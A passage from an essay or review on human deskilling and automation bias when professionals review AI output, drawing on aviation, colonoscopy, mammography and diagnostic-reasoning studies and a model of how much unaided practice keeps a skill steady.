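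Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along with the computer and lose them if they don't. This is probably the best support that aviation offers for the substitution claim, since it implies that a conscientious reviewer could stay competent by reviewing. But they measured pilots' wandering thoughts and navigation errors on the same day, and an easily distracted pilot might navigate badly without having lost any skill. They also had no record of how well these pilots had navigated years earlier and no comparison group that had flown without the automation, so they could not measure a decline directly.

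The difference between the two kinds of skill is more convincing because it appeared in the same pilots. They had learned both to fly by hand and to navigate by beacon, and practised neither much, but they had far more trouble with the navigation.

Even manual skill depends somewhat on recent use. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach manually. Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice predicted the pilots' performance more strongly than total experience or time since flight school did. Ebbatson and colleagues found a similar link in a simulator in 2010. Casner and colleagues describe this kind of loss as rustiness, which seldom leads to a serious error.

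If the same is true of medicine, the doctor's skill depends more on what she did last month than on her fifteen years of earlier practice. But this evidence is also correlational, and pilots who fly by hand whenever they can may always have been good at it.

### The colonoscopy study and its critics

The closest evidence from medicine comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at centres that had introduced such software. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that these doctors performed without AI, and compared those done before the software was introduced with those done after its use had become routine.

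Each of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they worked with AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in unassisted procedures was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

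If AI caused this, the result is striking because the software replaced so little of the work. The doctors still steered the camera and could search the whole image themselves. A physician who receives a finished g-AMIE note hands over much more of the work.

Whether AI caused the decline is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises published criticism that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. Nobody assigned the patients at random, so if doctors tended to switch the software on for patients at higher risk, for example, the unassisted procedures would have had fewer adenomas to find. The adjusted analysis accounts for some of these differences, but only those the researchers measured. The study also now has a corrigendum, which restored a missing covariate (a factor included in the statistical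 adjustment), according to *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026).

Another objection is that the doctors may have looked less carefully without having become less able. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that other factors might explain the result, and a heavier workload is one candidate. The researchers did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the scope, so readers can't tell whether they were hurrying. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in London raised the possibility that doctors put less effort into their own decisions once an AI is there. Hospitals should care which explanation is right, because practice would help doctors who have lost skill, while tired doctors need a shorter list of procedures.

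Margondai and colleagues also note that the secondary outcomes did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The Hospitalist reports that among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before AI and 0.28 after. This increase could occur without any improvement in skill, because the average excludes patients in whom the doctor found no adenomas. If doctors started to miss patients who had only minor growths, those patients would drop out of the calculation, and the average would rise even if doctors found no more advanced adenomas than before.

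Multiplying the averages by the number of patients gives a fairer comparison: about 50 advanced adenomas in 795 procedures before and about 41 in 648 after, or roughly six per hundred both times. So the doctors seem to have found advanced growths as often as before, with the whole decline in patients with less serious ones. The later patients may simply have had fewer small growths. The decline could also reflect an early loss of skill, since a doctor who searches a little less thoroughly will presumably miss the inconspicuous growths first. The numbers are too small to rule out some decline in advanced adenomas as well.

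Despite all this, the evidence still supports the fall itself. It happened at every centre, according to The Hospitalist, though by very different amounts, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The cause is much less certain. Only 19 doctors took part, so a few who changed their habits could have moved the average. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) seems right to class the result as a signal, a label for findings from single studies or from designs open to other explanations.

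### Results from 2026

A Norwegian trial published in June found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI detection, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

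| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After it was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting level. Of the 13 doctors, six found fewer polyps than at the start, five found more and two found about the same number.

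This is reassuring about deskilling, but it contradicts the Polish result less than it seems to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, whereas Budzyń and colleagues looked at unassisted procedures while the same doctors were still using AI for others. Doctors who still use the software regularly may search differently even when it is off. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. If the Polish doctors had carried that habit into their unassisted work, it might have worn off after some months without AI, so the loss would be real but temporary. That would reassure a hospital that plans to give up the software, but even a temporary loss would be a problem if doctors had to work without it on the first day of an outage.

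The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose much skill by having it.

The Norwegian count also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors had become worse at finding small growths, the same count would have missed part of that loss. The Norwegian estimate is also too imprecise to rule out either a moderate loss or a small gain. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower part of that range overlaps with the Polish interval.

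Pedersen and colleagues discuss another study from 2026, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI to detect adenomas. The doctors did not get worse at detecting adenomas without AI. Those who were already good at it kept improving, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. But ordinary learning over three years of practice may have hidden a loss of skill.

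Critics of the idea that AI erodes skill can also point to calculators, which improved students' skills in two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, cited by Margondai and colleagues. But the same paper cites research in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. The results may differ because a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a driver with satellite navigation no longer plans the route. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI could do more damage than earlier tools because it composes the answer as well as storing and calculating, though they call this a hypothesis with limited support. If the hypothesis is right, a doctor risks losing little skill by using AI to look up a dose, and more by receiving a finished diagnosis from it.

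### How much practice keeps a skill steady

If a skill fades without use and recovers with practice, there should be some amount of practice that holds it level. Singh and colleagues built a model of this, and Bauer applied it to particular professions. It uses four quantities:

- *h* is the share of cases that a person works on instead of leaving them to the AI.
- π is the AI's failure rate, the share of cases on which it fails.
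- φ is the learning rate, or how fast a person learns from handling failures.
- γ is the loss rate, or how fast skill fades when the AI does the work.

Singh and colleagues assume that people learn from the cases in which they are involved and the AI fails, so learning is proportional to φ × π × *h*. People lose skill through the cases they leave to the AI, so loss is proportional to γ × (1 − *h*). (In the full model, both are also multiplied by the probability that the AI works and by the gap between the person's skill and the AI's, but these cancel out.) Skill holds steady when learning equals loss:

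φπ*h* = γ(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = γ / (φπ + γ).

If the AI fails less often, π falls, which shrinks the denominator and raises *h*. So the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of the work people need to be involved in to stay competent. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox. It expresses in algebra Bainbridge's point that people practise their skills by handling the failures that require them.

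For radiology, Bauer sets π at 0.10, φ at 0.40 and γ at 0.45, so skill fades slightly faster than it builds (γ/φ is about 1.13). The required share is then 0.45 / (0.04 + 0.45), or about 92%. His figures for software development, auditing and legal research are close to 75%, mainly because he assumes AI fails more often in those fields.

#### What checking a correct answer teaches

This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. Someone who defends the substitution claim would reply that a radiologist who carefully checks a correct AI reading learns something too. Bauer allows for this with another quantity, κ, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, checking a correct output teaches nothing. At 1, it teaches as much as handling a failure. The share of cases that teach something is no longer just π, because the AI's successes, which make up 1 − π of the cases, now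 count in proportion to κ:

*h* = γ / (φ[π + κ(1 − π)] + γ).

The table uses Bauer's φ and γ for radiology. The figures 0.92 and 0.67 are his, and the others are calculated from his formula.

| How often the AI fails | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of cases | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 10% of cases (Bauer's assumption) | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 1% of cases | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

At κ = 1, every case teaches the same amount, so the failure rate no longer affects the required share and the paradox disappears. At any lower value, a more reliable AI still raises the required share. At κ = 0.5, cutting the failure rate from 30% to 1% raises it by only about six percentage points, compared with twenty at κ = 0. Even a κ of 0.1 would lower Bauer's 92% to about 86%.

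Much depends on κ, which nobody has measured. Bauer thinks it is probably low, and cites an experiment in which inexperienced mammography readers did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That experiment shows that people can be bad at catching errors, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing from correct answers. Bauer calls κ the most valuable parameter to estimate directly.

Research on worked examples suggests that κ could be fairly high for beginners and lower for people who already know the basics. It may also vary within a skill, and is perhaps close to 1 for recognising a pattern but close to 0 for choosing which questions to ask. Two years of reviewing could then leave a doctor good at recognising a diagnosis but poor at reaching one, much as the pilots could still fly the aircraft but lost track of where they were.

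The other numbers are assumptions too. Bauer says he estimated only the sign and order of magnitude of his parameters. He used the disputed Polish study to justify a high loss rate for radiology, but only as a rough guide. When he tried loss rates 50% lower and 50% higher, the required share stayed between 85% and 94%. The result is that stable only if κ is near zero. At κ = 1, the same changes move the required share between 36% and 63%.

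The 92% figure assumes κ = 0, meaning that a radiologist learns from a case only if the AI fails on it. Bauer takes the figure to mean that radiologists must read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI. But a radiologist who reads a scan alone presumably learns about as much whether or not an AI would have read it correctly, as radiologists did before AI existed. If she learns as much from every scan she reads alone as from an AI failure, the share she must read alone is γ / (φ + γ), or 53%, however reliable the AI is.

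The model applies more narrowly than its formula suggests, covering only people whose unaided work is worse than the AI's. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone who works at least as well as the AI keeps their skill, so the best doctors in the clinic would lose none of theirs. The evidence from aviation gives little reason to believe that assumption.

Their account of employers is more persuasive. An employer who keeps people involved gives up some output today and gets it back only if those people later have to step in. As the AI becomes more reliable, they step in less often, so an employer who isn't worried about losing staff has less reason to keep them in practice. Yet the share of the work they must do to maintain the skill rises. Competition for staff can change the employer's incentive, because workers may prefer a job that builds their skills.

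Gan and Gan reach a similar conclusion for organisations that use an automated checker to help people find errors. They illustrate it with figures for two hypothetical organisations. The first has a very good checker and catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it decides that routine practice isn't worthwhile and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The second has a worse checker and catches 86.8% in normal times, but it keeps its people in practice and catches 75.0% when the checker first fails. The first organisation starts retraining at once and comes within six percentage points of the second within ten periods, but it misses more errors in the meantime.

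## When the tool is wrong: whether reviewers catch the error

A reviewer whose original skill has faded may still catch most of an AI system's mistakes, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. This is the strongest argument that skill at reviewing can replace the skill to do the work unaided. Few adults could solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0. But if a computer gives the answer x = 2, anyone who can do basic arithmetic can put 2 into the equation, get 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0, and confirm the answer without knowing how the computer found it.

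Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls checks like this one bounded and agrees that students can use them to confirm results they could never have produced. Other professions have bounded checks too. A junior lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, and a programmer can run a program on an input for which she knows the correct output.

Osano calls other checks unbounded. Suppose an AI system predicts the growth of a fish population with an exponential curve, which keeps getting steeper. A logistic curve, which levels off, may fit the early data about as well. To choose between them, a student has to know whether the fish will run short of food, which she can't learn by putting numbers back into the equations. Checking a proof is similar, since the reader must judge whether each step follows. Osano cites Selden and Selden (2003), who found that undergraduates can be poor at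 this and may judge a proof by its format or use of symbols.

The doctor reviewing Monday's note can't check "acid reflux" by substituting it into an equation. She could order a cheap heart tracing, but she would only think to do so if she already suspected the heart, and a normal tracing at rest doesn't rule out angina. A lawyer reviewing a plan to sue has even less evidence to check it against, because the case may take years and nobody will learn how a different strategy would have turned out. Osano argues that such checks require nearly as much competence as doing the work, and sometimes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

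This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits a puzzling result in medicine. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If good diagnoses were easy to recognise, the physicians with access should have adopted more of the model's. The trial did not measure why they didn't, and some may have asked the model poor questions. Sánchez suggests AI helps more with mammograms and colonoscopies because it marks a spot that the doctor can then examine.

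People also have to be willing to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five online studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. They accepted fewer when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much quicker than solving it, and also when a correct answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

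That is mildly encouraging, since it means employers can reduce over-reliance by making output easier to check. But it also suggests that reviewers will skip the check most often when it takes almost as much thought as the original task, which is when Osano thinks they need the most skill.

### Wrong statements and missing ones

Even with the equation, a reviewer can miss an error. It has three solutions, 1, 2 and 3, and putting 2 into it does not show that the other two are missing. To notice, the reviewer would have to know that a cubic equation can have three solutions, which is part of knowing how to solve one.

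Accepting something wrong is an error of *commission*, and failing to notice something missing is an error of *omission*. A draft helps a reviewer avoid errors of commission because it gives her specific statements to check. If the draft note lists a patient as never having smoked but he quit last year according to the transcript, she can find the contradiction by comparing the two.

A reviewer who checks the same list of statements can miss an omission. Once the doctor has matched every line of Monday's note to the transcript, she may feel finished, even though nobody asked about climbing stairs. Every case cited in a legal brief may exist and support the argument, but the brief may leave out a later decision that overruled one of them. Greengrass warns clinicians not to treat the lack of an AI alert as evidence against a diagnosis.

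A software test quickly checks what its author thought to test, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an empty file because nobody tried one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing AI agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests and that an agent would follow its plan. These shortcuts save a lot of time and probably work on most days. The same research found that developers had become so distant from the code that they had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems.

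Sánchez describes a direct test of whether breast-screening readers miss cancers that the AI misses. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

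These readers were compared with themselves, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference. They could find many of the cancers unaided but missed them when the software gave no prompt. If the result holds up, reviewers need more than the original skill to catch problems a tool fails to flag, because they also have to use that skill while the tool appears to be doing the job.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

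Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on commission, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides what happens to the patient next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. It was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave them reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

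Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. A 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, quotes Dratsch as surprised that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

That experiment used a simulated system, and two more recent ones help to interpret it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans, both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists,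 some of them advanced trainees who had completed a placement in breast radiology, written descriptions of breast images. Each description came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and the trainees were asked what should happen next.

| Experiment | Readers | Comparison | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings | Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% with correct AI | 19.8% |
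| | Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% with correct AI | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced (5) | 82.3% with correct AI | 45.5% |
| Aneurysm experiment: scans rated unremarkable despite a false AI mark | Inexperienced | 63.3% without AI | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% without AI | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% without AI | 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct choice of next step | Early-stage trainees (10) | 77.3% with correct AI | 45.3% |
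| | Advanced trainees (10) | 90.7% with correct AI | 89.3% |

In all three experiments, people with more experience were better at resisting wrong output. We would expect this if original skill helps reviewers catch errors, and it counts against the idea that a beginner can be a competent reviewer. But experience is only a rough stand-in for original skill. Someone who has read mammograms for more than 15 years is probably also more confident and more used to disagreeing with colleagues.

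The aneurysm figures suggest that such things matter. Without AI, the three groups rated nearly the same share of these scans unremarkable. They differed only when the software had marked something. The inexperienced readers apparently gave up judgements they could make alone. Each group had only three readers, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the British screening study.

Dratsch and colleagues had no such baseline. They compared mammograms on which the AI was right with mammograms on which it was wrong, so their figures can't show how many of the misread mammograms the radiologists would have read correctly alone. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists differed by only five percentage points. The most experienced did much better, but there were only five of them, and they still misread more than half of those mammograms.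 Sánchez adds that real systems make far fewer mistakes than the study's 12 in 40, and that no patient was at risk in the study.

The experiment also can't show what happens when a skill fades, because it compared people with different amounts of experience, and none of the groups were experts who had spent years reviewing AI output instead of reading images themselves. When the AI was right, the three groups were within three percentage points of each other, so a hospital that judged its radiologists by their daily results would have had no reason to think that some were much more vulnerable to the AI's errors than others.

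The advanced trainees did much better than the experts in the mammography experiment, probably because the errors in their task were easier to see. The wrong risk estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the findings were already written down, so a trainee who understood them could see that the estimate didn't fit. The advanced trainees gave the wrong estimates a median confidence score of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage trainees gave them 3. As AI systems improve, such crude errors will presumably become rarer, and the remaining ones may be more like those in the mammography experiment.

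Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Junior doctors have always had to decide when to contradict a consultant, but an AI system can give advice on every case.

### Warnings and courses in AI

A hospital might hope to solve the problem by teaching its doctors about AI, which is much quicker than giving them 15 years of experience. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians,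 the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these averages cover all six cases and scores fell only on the three with flawed recommendations, the drop on those three was about twice as large.

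The course did not fully protect these doctors from the AI's errors. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 20 points or the same 14. The trial also didn't compare doctors with different levels of medical skill, so it can't show whether training in review works better for people who can also make the diagnosis unaided.

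*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested warnings in a later trial. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating calculated from the judgements of three different language models. The physicians who saw these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

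This is a useful gain from a simple measure, similar to Dratsch's suggestion in the RSNA release to show radiologists how confident the system was. But the aid helps by making errors easier to notice. Other AI models do part of the checking and flag where the physician should look, so the result doesn't mean that she became better at finding errors herself. If all the models make the same mistake, she may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case warning together, so it can't show which of them helped.

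Other research gives some reason to doubt that general knowledge about AI can replace knowledge of the subject. Varone and colleagues report that in several studies people's subject expertise predicted how well they worked with AI, but their prompting skill did not. Specific training in errors may also have limits, since the airline pilots who had practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the others when they met an unfamiliar one. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI support if they have AI-literacy training. That could well be true, but doctors can learn to make better use of good advice without getting better at spotting bad advice.

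### Committing to an answer first

If people give up sound judgements when they see an AI's answer, one remedy is to make them write down their own answer first. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that interrupts a quick decision so that people think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these designs to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative before she accepts a diagnosis.

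Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

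| Questions | No AI | AI suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, to 27%, but people with no AI still did much better, at about 49%. The 27% combines the three designs, so we can't tell from it how well committing to an answer before seeing the AI's works by itself. If people who committed first also started at about 49%, some may have dropped a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

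The forcing designs did not significantly improve accuracy across all the questions. They helped people reject wrong suggestions, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they also made people less likely to accept correct ones. The averages imply that people using these designs chose the right ingredient on roughly 67% of the questions that the AI got right, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. At those rates, forcing would lower average accuracy if the AI made mistakes on fewer than about one question in five. A clinic could still reasonably use forcing, because the five-point difference could be chance and one missed cancer may matter more than several unnecessary doubts. But it should expect forcing to look worse in its monthly figures as the AI improves.

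People also liked and trusted the more effective designs less. This matters where staff can find ways around a tiresome step. If a doctor has to enter a diagnosis forty times a day before seeing the AI's draft, she can type the first thing that comes to mind.

Later tests of forcing designs have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This may be because a pause helps only if the person uses it to think and knows enough to reach a good answer.

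These experiments mainly concern wrong suggestions. Committing to an answer first might help even more with omissions, although that is a guess. If Monday's doctor reads only the patient's complaint and writes down "reflux, angina, ulcer", she will then look in the transcript for details that distinguish them, and may notice that nobody asked about climbing stairs. This only works if she can think of angina without help. She is also doing part of the original work on every case, so success with this design would only weakly support the claim that reviewing can replace that work.

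### Which silent errors a reviewer is likely to catch

The experiments grouped people by medical experience or gave them a course in AI. They did not compare people by how long they had reviewed AI output, so any estimate for a practised reviewer is partly guesswork. The table gives a judgement for someone who has reviewed AI output for years and whose original skill has faded.

| Error in the draft | Example | What she needs in order to catch it | Will she catch it? |
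|---|---|---|---|
| It contradicts its source | The note gives a different dose from the transcript | Time to compare the two | Usually |
| It fails a cheap independent check | The brief cites a case that doesn't exist | The habit of running the check | Usually, even with little original skill |
| It draws the wrong conclusion from facts she can see | The AI gives a mammogram the wrong category | Her own reading, and the confidence to keep it | Often not |
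| It leaves out something important | The program can't handle an empty file | Her own idea of what a complete answer contains | Seldom, unless she has met the same gap before |
| It solves the wrong problem well | The contract is sound, but the client shouldn't sign any contract yet | A fresh look at the client's situation | Seldom |

The first two kinds of error may well be the most common, and reviewers who catch them reliably do valuable work. A firm could also make some of the harder errors easier to catch. If somebody notices that the system often forgets to ask whether chest discomfort comes on with exertion, the clinic can add that question to a checklist, so even a doctor who would never have thought of it can see that the answer is missing. But this only works once somebody has noticed the gap.

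An experienced reviewer may know a similar list from memory. After two years with the same system, she may know that it is unreliable about exertion and overconfident about rashes, which a better diagnostician who has never used it would not know. This is probably the best argument for treating reviewing as a separate skill. But the skill depends on her finding out which of her past approvals were wrong, and on the system staying the same. When the supplier replaces the model, she may keep checking for mistakes that the new one doesn't make.

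## When the tool is gone: framing and finishing a case unaided

Knowing an AI system's habitual mistakes doesn't help a doctor while the system is down, because there is no draft to check. To finish the case of a patient who feels dizzy, she has to do every step that the system has done for her over the past two years.

### From a complaint to a decision

Suppose the woman says she has been dizzy for a week, she sleeps badly, the bus makes her feel sick, her sister had a stroke and she has some new tablets. The doctor has to separate the facts that might matter, such as the tablets, from those that probably don't, such as the bad sleep.

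Then the doctor has to state the problem. *Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning* (Bowen, 2006) calls this the *problem representation*, a short summary of the patient's story in more general medical terms. "Brief light-headedness on standing, soon after starting a blood-pressure tablet" suggests the tablet is the cause, while "constant dizziness that began suddenly, with trouble walking" suggests the inner ear or a stroke. The woman's account so far fits either summary, so the doctor can't choose between them yet.

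The doctor needs to think of possible explanations and decide what to find out next. A good question helps tell these explanations apart. If the dizziness comes only when the woman stands up, the tablet becomes a more likely cause. If the woman can't cross the room without holding on to something, the doctor has to think seriously about a stroke. At some point the doctor has to stop, either because anything dangerous now seems unlikely enough or because the woman needs to go to hospital whatever the exact cause.

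In practice these steps overlap. For *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka watched experienced physicians interview actors playing patients. The physicians thought of a few possible explanations within minutes and used them to decide what to ask, rather than collecting all the facts before interpreting them. So if the doctor doesn't think of a stroke, she won't ask about walking, and she may never hear the fact that would have made her think of one.

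Elstein and colleagues also found that physicians who did well on one case often did poorly on another, and that those with the best reputations did not use a noticeably different method from the rest. Much of diagnostic skill therefore seems to be knowledge of particular kinds of case. This gives the substitution claim some support on Tuesday, because two years of reading notes about dizziness have probably kept much of the doctor's knowledge of it fresh, though they have done nothing for her knowledge of feverish babies.

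g-AMIE normally takes all of these steps for the physician. A programmer who writes her own prompts still selects facts and states the problem, so an outage leaves her with fewer unfamiliar steps.

Finishing the case is probably easier for our doctor than starting it, because she has edited treatment plans every day. She has to choose a treatment, decide whether the woman can go home, and tell her which symptoms mean she should come back.

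### Experiments that took the AI away

Several experiments from 2026 tested people just after they lost an AI assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, the trials of 1,222 people that Fan's position paper summarises. In the first, 354 adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant every problem and its solution, so a participant could get the solution by typing "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

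The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, and the third used reading comprehension questions with 201 people. The table shows how participants did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
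| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers analysed only people who had solved at least three of the first 12 problems, which was easy with an AI supplying the answers. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions probably remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before anyone could use the AI. The gap in accuracy shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

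The comparison groups had just done a series of similar problems by themselves, so the experiments can't separate the harm of having had an AI from the benefit of having practised. This hardly matters for the substitution claim, though, because its strongest version compares a reviewer with a colleague who has been doing the work.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people might give up sooner. After getting answers in seconds, they may find unaided work slower and harder than they otherwise would. They also miss the chance to learn what they can manage alone. A doctor could do something similar to clicking "skip" by sending the dizzy woman to hospital without working out whether she needs to go. That would be safe for the woman, but if every doctor in the clinic did it during an outage, the hospital would soon have noticeably more patients.

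In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked it for hints or clarification and 89% for those who had not used it. The three groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who did not use it for answers may have done better because they were more interested in fractions.

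#### When help costs something or leaves work to do

Choice is also a problem in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), a study of 124 people who solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues for putting six objects in order. Participants worked alone, then had 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could ask for help, then worked alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object and took a fraction of a point off the participant's score.

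In the last phase, once the help had gone, the three randomly assigned groups were about equally accurate. The group that had been given the cheapest help was slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group that had never had any. A doctor who is just as accurate but a fifth slower might go unnoticed on a quiet afternoon, but would be noticed when many patients are waiting. People who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and those who had never asked placed 3.86, but this comparison is less fair because anyone who found the puzzles difficult had more reason to ask.

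Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found no reliable difference in unaided play between people who had used a chat assistant and people who had not. Participants first played the last part of a game of Othello, in which two players capture each other's discs on a 64-square board. The 111 players with the assistant finished with about 27 discs on average, and the 100 without it with about 22. Everyone then played two new positions alone. The players who had had help finished with 0.25 more discs per game, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. They also rated their unaided play as more successful than the other players rated theirs, so the help seems to have raised their confidence more than their skill.

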